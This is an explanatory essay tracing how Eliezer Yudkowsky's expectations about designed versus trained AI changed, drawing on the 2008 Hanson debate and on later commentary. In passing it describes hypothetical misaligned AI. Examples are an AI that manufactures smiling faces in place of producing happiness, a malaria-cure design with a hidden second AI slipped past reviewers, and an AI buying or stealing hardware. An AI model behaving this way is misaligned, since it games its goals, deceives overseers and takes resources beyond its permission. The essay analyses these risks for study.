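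This concession was limited, because Yudkowsky accepted a trained vision system but not a trained AI. He estimated that getting the goals right was 10% of the work on Friendly AI. The other 90% was building the rest of the AI "to an unusually rigorous standard", so that those goals kept working as it improved itself.

### Amodei's and Steinhardt's objections

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start. He said that the more technical work you do on safety, the later you can add it. In his view, building it in from the start takes the least technical work but requires persuading many more people to do things your way.

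He also thought that Yudkowsky was worrying about systems too crude to become powerful. A program that blindly repeated whatever had succeeded in the last 10,000 trials would fail at ordinary tasks because the world keeps changing, so any AI that got far would already be robust to change. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had selected human brains in this way, and that they work but go wrong in surroundings unlike those they evolved in. He added that becoming superintelligent would change many more things at once, and that an AI, unlike a person, could edit its own code.

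His example was an AI meant to make people happy. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its programmers see 10,000 successes and conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world was too brittle. Yudkowsky said that the AI understood the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

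Amodei suggested that most AIs capable of ending the world might first fail for other reasons, such as false beliefs about how the world works. An AI that worked at all would then be more likely to be safe. Yudkowsky answered that evidence exposes mistaken beliefs but doesn't do the same for mistaken values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon see evidence against it, but if an error changes a tenth of its values, nothing it observes will show that anything is wrong. He said that working was necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

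This reply answers Amodei's point about false beliefs, but it doesn't settle how often training would produce bad values. Steinhardt thought builders would have strong commercial reasons to get goals right, and mentioned programs that infer a driver's preferences by watching the person drive. Yudkowsky objected that people had already supplied the categories those programs used, such as slippery and firm road. He didn't expect commercial systems to reach human levels of abstraction before a sudden jump in AI's ability.

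They also disagreed about statistics. Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that he trusted them to mean exactly what they said. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel had all been fine, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, agrees. After n successes and no failures, it puts the chance of failure next time at

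1/(n + 2)

which here is 1 in 1,002. But a superintelligence is not another draw from the same barrel, and an AI that rewrites itself has to draw many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,002 chance of corrupting its goals, the goals survive 1,000 rewrites with probability (1,001/1,002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 10,000 rewrites with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like mathematical proof at the core of self-modification, so that each rewrite would not add a fresh risk. He was content for the AI's reasoning about the outside world to be probabilistic.

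Karnofsky thought it was better to wait, because AI tools that showed people their plans instead of acting on them would make research on Friendliness far easier. Yudkowsky feared that people would follow plans they couldn't check. For example, an AI might supply a design for a malaria cure that contained a second, small AI, labelled as something like a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei replied that good tools for reading the AI's predictions ought to reveal the second AI, since a future with it would look very different from one without it.

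Amodei called transparency the "linchpin" of the disagreement. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people had found AI easier to make transparent. That discovery would weaken his case, because if people could understand a trained AI well enough, how it was made would matter much less.

### Neural networks "lost"

Yudkowsky did not expect AI researchers' habits to help much. He thought they found an algorithm that worked, then tried to understand it, and used it anyway if that proved too hard. In a chapter on machine ethics, he had imagined a bank whose opaque program turned down black applicants without being given their race, because it relied on something correlated with race. He said that something like this had since happened.

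But Yudkowsky also thought the field had become more transparent. He recalled a time when people admired neural networks because nobody understood them, and said of them, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that the newer kind, deep belief networks, let researchers look at intermediate units and see what categories the system was forming. He said the mystique had gone and people were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and "transparent internals".

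He had warned for years that an opaque AI might come first, but he was wrong about where the field was going, and in 2013 he didn't recognise neural networks as the leading candidate. Muehlhauser's idea of a kluge was only roughly right, since he pictured a collection of many algorithms. Both men deserve some credit for foreseeing an AI that its makers couldn't explain, but less for predicting how it would be built.

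### Whether these statements clarify the old view or replace it

The statements about which parts people must understand mostly clarify an old view. Yudkowsky had already included neural networks as components in 1998, and the careful evolutionary project he described in 2001 protected the goal system while evolving other parts separately. His reason in the 2008 chapter, that a self-improving AI must keep exactly the same target, also applies mainly to goals and self-modification. But in that chapter he called neural networks incompatible with Friendly AI and mentioned no exception for perception, so readers could reasonably have thought he rejected them altogether.

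His expectation of which kind of AI would come first changed gradually, beginning before he stopped work on his own seed AI in 2002. In September 1998 he wrote that thought had to be programmed by hand, but by 2001 he worried that faster computers would favour evolution. The chapter extended that worry to neural networks, and in 2013 he assumed that people would build an AI without knowing how it worked.

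The texts from 2006 onwards are therefore good evidence that the institute thought safe AI must be designed without predicting that designed AI would come first, though they are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had meant in 1998. By 2013 the institute's director seems to have expected the opposite of that prediction.

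## What Yudkowsky expected of AI architecture in the 2008 debates

When Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson in November and December 2008, he already thought that an AI could be safe only if its makers understood it. He also expected programmers to write the first general AI, whether or not it was safe, but thought that by default they wouldn't understand it very well. The page numbers below refer to the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, which contains the blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and a technical report from 2013.

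### What the debate was about

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* gives the motion for their live debate as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Someone could take either side without an opinion on whether people would design AI or train it.

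Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which kind of AI would come first, but they were comparing hand-written programs with copied brains. Hanson summarised their positions on 18 November 2008 (pages 25 to 27). Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. It might come through "direct hand-coding", based on a few big insights and many little ones, or through emulation (uploading). Hanson thought emulation was more likely to succeed first, because trends suggested it would take two to six decades, while most older AI researchers thought hand-coding was many decades from success. He took Yudkowsky to think hand-coding was more likely to succeed first.

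In the reply that appears in the book, Yudkowsky objected only that Hanson had given him too much credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion, so he presumably accepted the rest of Hanson's account. That account is the closest thing in the debate to a forecast that designed AI would come first, because it compares the chances that hand-coding or emulation would succeed first. But Hanson called the disagreement modest, so Yudkowsky may have given hand-coding only a slightly better chance. The comparison doesn't treat training as a separate route. And a hand-coded AI isn't a designed one if its programmers can't explain why it works.

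Hanson preferred emulation because of his view of what makes a mind powerful. He distinguished a mind's architecture, its most basic structure, from its content, the many small things it knows and can do, and he thought content mattered far more. He compared minds to cities. If someone built a city in the desert with better roads and subways than New York's, few people would move there, because a city is good mainly when lots of people are already there doing lots of particular things. Human brains already hold an enormous amount of content, and Hanson thought copying them was the most likely way to get it into computers (page 461).

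Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly about architecture (page 406). His main evidence was that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans but don't compete with us in any branch of science. Hanson answered that humans had pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned, and he doubted that many more advantages of that size were left to find.

### Programmers with shallow insight

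On 3 December Yudkowsky described three ways in which AI development might go (pages 273 to 275). In each of them programmers create the AI, but they understand it to different degrees:

- **Tricks that work.** Programmers with little or no fundamental insight create a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very clever human, comes to understand intelligence, and then quickly becomes superintelligent.
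- **Pushed along by researchers.** Programmers with partial insight create a mind that does many things well but can't do much to improve itself. The researchers keep improving it, perhaps quite smoothly, until it reaches average human ability.
- **A planned route.** Programmers with strong insight create a mind that can modify itself with provable precision.

Yudkowsky called the tricks "the major nightmare scenario" for how an unFriendly AI might arise. The planned route was the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI. He was again claiming that safe AI must be designed, and he also gave two other ways of getting a very capable AI.

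Yudkowsky thought the version in which researchers do the pushing was less likely, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. That version sounds rather like the development of trained AI, although he didn't mention training. He thought such a mind could not progress smoothly past the level of a very clever human and become mildly superhuman without gaining insight into its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. This forecast is about the course of AI progress, and it applies to a trained AI as much as to any other.

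These were possibilities, and Yudkowsky later explained that he preferred to ask whether something was "allowed to happen" than to concentrate on one prediction (page 375). But on 11 December he said that the default was an unFriendly AI "built by researchers with shallow insights" (page 403), and that the desired case was a Friendly AI built with deep insight. In 2001 his default scenario had been a seed AI "designed for self-improvement", so he had become less confident that the first people to build AI would understand what they were doing.

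Yudkowsky may have used "default" to mean only what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, in which case he could still have hoped that the effort would succeed. If he meant the most likely outcome, he could have expected programmers to write the first general AI without expecting it to be a designed one. For example, if he had given hand-written AI a 0.8 chance of coming first, and a 0.75 chance that such an AI would come from shallow insight, the chance that a designed AI came first would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

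One passage does suggest that he hadn't considered training as a separate possibility. On page 237 he says that natural selection builds the basic algorithms of human minds, and that an AI's are built by "either human programmers or, after some point, the AI itself". Gradient descent is neither. But he was setting up an argument about self-improvement, so the passage is better evidence of what he took for granted than that he had considered training and rejected it.

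### Five expectations about how AI would work

None of Yudkowsky's more specific claims about architecture implies that the first AI will be designed, but some fit that prediction better than others.

| Expectation | Pages | Bearing on design |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs only a modest number of further deep insights | 359, 444–445 | Fits design, but also fits a simple learning algorithm |
| Algorithms matter more than hardware | 266, 601, 613, 627–628 | Fits design, but also fits an efficient learning algorithm |
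| A desktop computer of 2008 could run a human-level mind | 256–257 | Fits design, but leaves open how anyone would find the program |
| A small project could win | 436, 458 | Mostly neutral |
| AIs will differ too much to share what they learn | 278–281 | Neutral |

#### How many insights

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights", but didn't give a number. In 2011 he guessed that about ten were still missing. He was sure the number wasn't one or a thousand, and thought it probably wasn't a hundred. He admitted this was largely intuition. He had looked at how much an encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain, and used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality as an example of an insight of the size he meant.

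He also argued from the size of the human genome. It contains about 750 megabytes, and he thought at least 90% of it was junk, which leaves no more than 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. He concluded that the brain's design can't be all that complicated.

This argument supports a simple learning algorithm at least as well as it supports design. Seventy-five megabytes can't contain everything an adult knows, so adults must learn most of it. Somebody might discover ten insights about how to make a network learn and still have no idea what the trained network is doing.

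The claim leans towards design because of the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. His standard example was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for something definite, such as rain or wet grass, and the arrows between the points carry probabilities. People can follow the arrows and see why the program assigns a high probability to rain. An AI built from ten ideas of that sort would be much easier to explain than a large neural network.

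Hanson objected that a few insights wouldn't be enough for one project to take over the world. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its ability by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario had to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes about 66 doublings. Yudkowsky replied that people might spend years pushing the AI to the critical point, and that it would then need another two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology (page 400). That is between 7 and 20 doublings, so twenty insights might be enough on Yudkowsky's figures. But the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Hanson was measuring something like total economic output.

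#### Algorithms, hardware and the desktop computer

Yudkowsky thought that computer hardware was far ahead of the theory of AI. People had extremely fast machines but didn't know how to make them think, so whoever worked out how might see a sudden jump in ability.

Yudkowsky made the estimate about desktop computers in a comment on 2 December 2008. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human one needed less power, and could run on a desktop machine of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

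His reason was that neurons are much slower than processors. A neuron fires at most a hundred or so times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps in that time, while a two-gigahertz processor can take two billion. He thought the brain used its enormous number of neurons mainly to make up for this slowness, and that a well-designed program wouldn't have to compensate in this way.

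All this concerns the computing power needed to *run* a mind, and producing one may take much more. The small tic-tac-toe network, for example, needs far less computation to choose a move than to learn the game. So even if a human-level mind would fit on a desktop, people might need a building full of computers to produce it by training. The estimate shows what Yudkowsky thought good design could achieve, but it doesn't show that he expected designers to succeed first.

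Yudkowsky still put algorithms first in the 2013 report. According to the extracts in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, he thought the quality of a mind mattered more than its size or speed, and that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic". He wrote that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", but he couldn't rule out that a large agency would develop it on huge amounts of hardware from the start. In 2011, Hanson held nearly the opposite view. He thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architectures contributed little to that success (page 497).

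The report's main subject was what happens when an AI puts its intelligence into becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced the question with a nuclear reactor, where a number k gives the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below one and keeps growing if k is above one. In an AI, k would stand for the further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k stays below one, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

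1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements. With k = 0.9 the total is ten, and the AI then stops improving. With k = 1.1 the sum has no limit. A real AI's k would change as it went along, and Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate it precisely.

He suggested that such an AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware. A trained AI could do either, so the argument doesn't depend on how people made the first version. He also acknowledged that nobody had a strong grasp of the range of possible thinking algorithms, or of how hard it would be to improve a general AI. This should have limited his confidence about which algorithms would first produce general AI.

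#### A small project with its own architecture

In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team, much like those already trying to build general AI, would combine some deep insights of its own with what others had published and build an AI able to reprogram itself. He expected this AI to be a prototype, even if it used some published code.

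The word "programming" suggests code that people wrote, and a basement doesn't have room for much hardware. Otherwise this is a claim about who will succeed, not how, since a small team could equally well stumble on a powerful learning algorithm. Hanson added detail by describing a team of geniuses who see deep into the mysteries of mind and create a seed AI (pages 386 to 387). Yudkowsky said that this account didn't represent his views, so it isn't reliable evidence of what he expected.

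Yudkowsky thought one project could keep its lead partly because it would be hard for AIs to exchange what they had learned. If two AIs each see an apple and form their own concept of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if they run the same code. Exchange would be harder still between AIs with different architectures, and he couldn't imagine it happening directly between any two of the designs he had seen at conferences. Improvements to one AI's code would be equally hard to sell to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then settle on a standard, which makes sharing easier.

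This disagreement has no bearing on whether people would design AI or train it. The AIs Yudkowsky described form their concepts by learning, and two neural networks trained separately might well have different internal languages. By 2013, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he was a little less sure of the point about code, because the makers of chess programs had benefited from sharing techniques (page 663).

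### Cyc and learning from raw data

Yudkowsky should have liked Cyc if he had wanted people to write every part of an AI by hand. Cyc was Lenat's collection of common-sense facts, which people entered in a form that a program could reason with. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so he thought people would have to supply knowledge until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson defended Cyc on 1 December 2008 in the post *I Heart Cyc* (pages 225 to 230).

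Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, because its ability doesn't depend on what anyone calls the pieces. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake, because it had tokens with suggestive names and no understanding of what they referred to. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the Moon.

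Hanson had a good reply to the test. He pointed out that conversation is also an ability, and that a person who had to replace every word with a random symbol couldn't converse either. But the test still shows what Yudkowsky wanted from an AI. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn many things, rather than already knowing them.

On 6 December, after Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (page 341), Yudkowsky asked whether a baby didn't do something similar. Hanson answered that a baby's genes already specify what sorts of pattern to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of AI, except that his AI would start with substantially *less* built in. The programmers would have to supply ways of updating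 beliefs on evidence, representing causes and drawing logical conclusions. As it developed, the AI would do some of the work that evolution had done for the baby.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to get most of its knowledge from data, which put him closer than Hanson to the idea behind trained AI. He wanted people to design the learning machinery. Critics who say he expected programmers to type in everything an AI knows are attributing to him a position he argued against.

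### Neural networks in 2008

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, published on 7 December (pages 344 to 351), deals with neural networks more directly than any other post in the debate. It begins with a conversation Yudkowsky once had about his work. A man asks whether he is using neural networks, and Yudkowsky answers, "I think emphatically not." The man is surprised, since neural networks solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky makes two objections.

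One of Yudkowsky's arguments about method is that not knowing how a network solves a problem can't be what makes the network work. Someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will struggle to build a flying machine, because he needs the concept of lift. This argument is a reason to expect slow progress from people who copy the brain without understanding it, and the success of trained AI counts against the argument.

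The other objection is about safety, and it concerns what people can know. Yudkowsky says that "even if you could do that", you couldn't predict a good outcome, and for all you knew the AI would "go out and slaughter orphans". He grants, for the sake of argument, that the method works, so the success of trained AI doesn't refute this objection.

He then lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

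1. Buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the Internet.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI, using a really huge amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky says that the hope of succeeding in such a way is "not necessarily false". He accepts that duplicating a brain and evolving an AI will both work eventually, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He doesn't say the same about running neural networks on a supercomputer, the proposal most like what later happened. Since he had just listed that proposal, leaving it out here evidently means that he thought it less certain to work than evolution. But he doesn't say that it will fail, and his main complaint is that all five proposals encourage people to give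 up on understanding intelligence.

On page 283 of the debate, Yudkowsky asks who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network". He is referring to an uploaded human brain looking for work in an economy of faster and more reliable AIs, not to a trained AI.

In 2011 an audience member asked whether it would be a turning point when people created software they couldn't understand. Yudkowsky said that this wasn't a key part of how he pictured events. He added that, other things being equal, not understanding your own software is bad, and Hanson agreed.

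Since Yudkowsky accepted that brain-copying and evolution would work in the end, he could expect design to come first only if the necessary insights arrived sooner. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he takes encouragement from chemistry, which once seemed as mysterious as intelligence does now but became much easier to work on once scientists understood it. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and asked how often powerful insights come along and how many AI would need. He didn't find the record so far encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time (page 351). A forecast that designed AI would come first requires the answer to both to be yes, and the post argues mainly that the insights exist.

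## How later critics and defenders have read the record

Most people who have gone back to these texts wanted to know how far to trust Yudkowsky's current warnings about AI. Few asked directly whether he had expected designed AI to come first. They usually answer that question in passing, with a word such as "hand-coded" or "agnostic", and several of their answers don't match the texts.

### The early dates and the plan to build AI

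In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk any more than to other clever people who have thought about it for a long time. He acknowledged that he had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look overconfident and that he hadn't fully read some of the works he summarised, and he put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%.

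Two of Garfinkel's examples are predicted dates. One is Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", which supports Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence but has no bearing on what kind of AI would come first. The other is a 2001 guess that an AI would pass human ability by 2020.

A defender who replied under the post quoted more of the passage containing this guess. It begins "Our best guess", refers to "our final-stage AI", and includes the caveat that the estimate was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". This confirms that the guess was about the institute's own project and depended on funding. Garfinkel is still right that the guess was very confident for so small a project.

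The same defender thought it unfair to bring up such old opinions. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. The disavowal may affect how much the early errors should count against his later views, but it doesn't change what the early texts claimed.

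Garfinkel also quotes the documentation for Flare, the institute's abandoned programming language. The documentation predicts that Flare will solve problems no other language realistically could, and it describes the institute's mission as building "a computer program far before its time". Nobody else would be expected to build such a program yet, so the description fits a plan to get ahead of the field better than a forecast of what the field would do.

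Garfinkel also cites Yudkowsky's advice to people who wanted to become seed AI programmers. Yudkowsky told them that he had a deeper theory than the one in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and that with it the project "may be able to get by with fewer people", provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky thought a very small team could create general AI. This is a fair reading, and it means Yudkowsky was claiming that design was workable.

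Garfinkel comes closest to the question of designed versus trained AI when he discusses Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He quotes the passage about "a brain in a box in a basement" and attributes the emphasis on coding, rather than training, to how people built AI at the time. The passage gives him some support, because it describes a "programming team" and Yudkowsky introduces it as a picture of how events are "likely to go down", which makes it a forecast of a sort. But Yudkowsky doesn't contrast coding with training there. Garfinkel added the contrast in 2022, when its importance was already clear. He also calls the scenario Yudkowsky's median one, which is too precise a description of something Yudkowsky said he and his colleagues "tend to visualize".

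In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel put his main claim about AI takeoff more carefully, saying that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff because the arguments for one had significant gaps. This claim is about speed, and someone could accept it whatever Yudkowsky had expected about design.

### The debate with Hanson, item by item

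In 2023, the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn reviewed the whole debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn phrased each claim so that Yudkowsky supported it and Hanson opposed it, and judged whose readers would have been less surprised by later events.

| Claim | Whose view did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before copied brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
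| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project mostly won't help another | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Unclear, and Yudkowsky probably never claimed it |

1a3orn gave Hanson a small lead, but allowed that other weightings could make it anything from a draw to a clear win. If each of Hanson's three wins counts for 1 point and the item on copied brains gives Yudkowsky ½, Yudkowsky draws level only if Cyc counts for 2½. But 1a3orn describes the item about improvements as a mirror of the one about exchange. If those two are one disagreement, Hanson has 2 points, and Yudkowsky needs only 1½ from Cyc to draw level.

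Some of the people who replied to 1a3orn would have decided the item about exchange in Yudkowsky's favor. 1a3orn had pointed out that people can merge two networks by averaging their weights. These respondents said that this works only when the networks share a starting point and early training, and that companies mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones.

None of the seven items is about whether people would design AI or train it. This is partly because 1a3orn was listing disagreements, which leaves out anything Yudkowsky and Hanson both took for granted. The omission suggests that the two never argued about this, but Yudkowsky may still have had an expectation. 1a3orn also admits to having skimmed parts of the book and perhaps missed some predictions.

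The item on copied brains is the most relevant here. 1a3orn describes the AI in question as algorithms "manually coded by humans", which matches Hanson's phrase "direct hand-coding", but scores the claim as if it covered any kind of AI. Yudkowsky gets the point because AI "seems well on its way", and the AI that was on its way in 2023 was trained. If the claim was that *hand-coded* AI would beat copied brains, the success of trained AI doesn't confirm it, because neither hand-coding nor brain copying had produced a general AI. If the claim was that any kind of AI would beat copied brains, Yudkowsky deserves the point, but the item is not evidence about design.

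1a3orn thought that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky about computing power would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing used for large training runs doubled about every six months. A commenter answered that using a network's weights takes far less computing than finding them, and that a language model can run on a laptop. The reply was that the laptop models of 2023 were much less capable than the largest ones and couldn't go on learning. Yudkowsky had said that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as formidable as a human mind, which can go on learning.

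Another commenter defended hand-written AI more directly, by denying that language models were on the way to general AI. The commenter held that slowly writing algorithms was still the only way to make progress towards it, so it was too early to say that design had failed. This defence is consistent, but it was much easier to maintain in 2023 than it is now.

1a3orn also preserved a joke from the 2011 live debate, in which Yudkowsky called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". The joke is good evidence of what the institute wanted to do. The word "carefully" also suggests that he thought someone could start an intelligence explosion carelessly.

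### Hand-coded then, grown now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter explains that present AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning they come out of an automatic training process that nobody fully understands. The book argues that people therefore can't put the values they want into such systems.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier thinks the book changed its account of AI without changing its conclusions. She writes that the models in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts were "hand-coded", each with its own architecture, and that he was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. She asks why he reached the same conclusion in 2006, "when he assumed that AIs would be crafted", if the reason to expect alien values is now that people cannot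 craft an AI.

Collier quotes no passage for either description. "Hand-coded" is a fair summary of the AI that Yudkowsky expected in the debate, where programmers create the machine in all three of his scenarios. But the claim about 2006 is too strong. In the draft of his chapter on global risk, written that year, Yudkowsky already warned about researchers who build an AI without deeply understanding it. He assumed that a *Friendly* AI would be crafted, but not that every AI would be.

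Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Collier supposes Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on any particular architecture, and Harms emphatically agrees. He thinks the book discusses present systems because readers know them, because they show how little their makers understand, and because they determine what tools people have for controlling AI. On this reading, the opacity of trained AI is one large reason for worry among several. That would explain how Yudkowsky could expect disaster from both kinds of AI, and it answers Collier's question reasonably well.

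Harms and Collier also disagree about what the 2006 argument was. Collier says it concerned a sudden change in an AI's values as it became superintelligent. Harms remembers the problem as nobody knowing how to write the right values into an AI, or a process that would arrive at them. The old texts contain both worries. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware has the wrong goal from the start, while his demand that an AI keep exactly the same target through every rewrite is about goals that change. Harms does not respond to the remark that Yudkowsky had assumed AIs would be crafted.

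Harms also reports a 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky about near misses. Yudkowsky's posts of the 2000s had warned about these, giving examples such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. According to Harms, he said that the new book gives them less emphasis because "the current technology is bad enough" that a near miss is unlikely. Programmers can miss narrowly only if they can put most of what they want into the machine. The older warning therefore applied to programmers with much finer control over an AI's goals than anyone has over a trained network, and Yudkowsky now recognises that training has made that warning less relevant.

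### Whether he denied that neural networks could work

*When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, 2023) compares Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* with a talk he gave in 2023. In the post, he complained that people were still selling neural networks as a revolutionary idea even though they had failed to produce real AI in thirty years, but he didn't think this failure alone licensed "any conclusions in particular". In the talk, he guessed that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", the type of network behind modern language models. By then he plainly expected trained AI to come first.

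The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who paid early attention to how neural networks improve with size, replied that less had changed than Bouchard thought. Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky had "never denied that neural nets can work" and had mainly objected that nobody could see inside them well enough to make them safe. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky's mistake was about timing, which almost everyone else had also got wrong. Gwern recalled that in 2008 even an enthusiastic laboratory had little more to show than a win in a contest on handwritten digits.

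"Never" is too strong, because Yudkowsky denied in 1998 that thought appears by magic inside a neural network and wrote that it has to be programmed by hand. Gwern's account fits 2008 better, but it covers only Yudkowsky's warning that networks would be unsafe and leaves out that he also made fun of the hope that they would become intelligent. In a comment from that period he described himself as "no fan of neurons".

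Both critics and defenders cite a robot that Yudkowsky praised in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*. It ran on a network of about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders knew how the network worked. Defenders take his praise as proof that he had nothing against neural networks. Critics answer that he liked this one because people had designed it. The critics have the stronger argument, because his praise for a designed network isn't evidence of whether he thought training could produce a mind.

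One critic made a more basic objection to the whole line of defence, writing that if none of the other approaches "ever had a chance", it doesn't help much to say that Yudkowsky only thought they would be safer. This is a strong point against the institute's plan and the claim that design was workable. It doesn't refute the claim that only designed AI can be safe, which could be true even if people are unable to build a safe AI.

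Another defender suggested that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the success of modern networks, he would probably not have said so publicly because he thought them dangerous. A critic replied that he could have published a cryptographic hash of the prediction, a short string computed from the text that would have kept it secret but let anyone confirm later that he had already written it. No one has shown that he did, and he deserves no credit for a forecast that nobody can check.

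### Claims that changed as people repeated them

Critics often say that Yudkowsky bet on symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols. In a 2023 question, Bouchard recalled a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky said that neural networks weren't the royal road to general AI. Bouchard thought Yudkowsky had also leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly.

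Two years later, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Bouchard said flatly that Yudkowsky had still been claiming around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was the more likely route. Another commenter quoted a sentence from *Logical or Connectionist AI?* in which Yudkowsky says that old-fashioned symbolic systems won't produce a general intelligence, however large the computer. Someone else asked Bouchard to find the Facebook discussion. In January 2026 Bouchard looked up the old comments and added a note saying that the earlier account had got important details wrong and that readers should treat it as "unreliable memory".

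Bouchard deserves credit for checking and saying so. The episode also shows how easily people confuse hand-coded AI with symbolic AI. Yudkowsky had rejected both the symbolic and neural-network schools in 1998, and the design he wanted belonged to neither.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often argued with Yudkowsky, wrote a sentence that caused a similar mistake. It mentioned Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction about the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists later found, and his view that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. In 2025 a writer discussing whether a small project could build superintelligence reported that Christiano had called both of these failed predictions. A commenter pointed out that the word "incorrectly" in Christiano's sentence applied only to the Higgs boson. The writer agreed and changed the wording to say that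 Christiano had offered the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment.

The correction matters because Christiano thought the idea of a few people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, but he didn't say events had already proved it false. The passage he cited, on page 436 of the debate, is the one about the basement, so it concerns the size of the project more than the method.

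### The defence that he was agnostic

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered Bouchard in the same discussion of the fundraiser. He said Yudkowsky had been "fairly agnostic" about how people would build general AI for as long as he had known him. Sabien said that Yudkowsky had guesses about which methods would work, and that some were wrong, but he called the choice between symbolic AI and neural networks a "non-crucial sidebar". He compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

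Sabien's description fits the later record fairly well. In December 2008 Yudkowsky set out three ways AI development might go, and the institute's FAQ listed several routes without choosing one. The description doesn't fit the record from 1998, but Sabien was speaking from personal acquaintance and didn't claim to have known Yudkowsky then.

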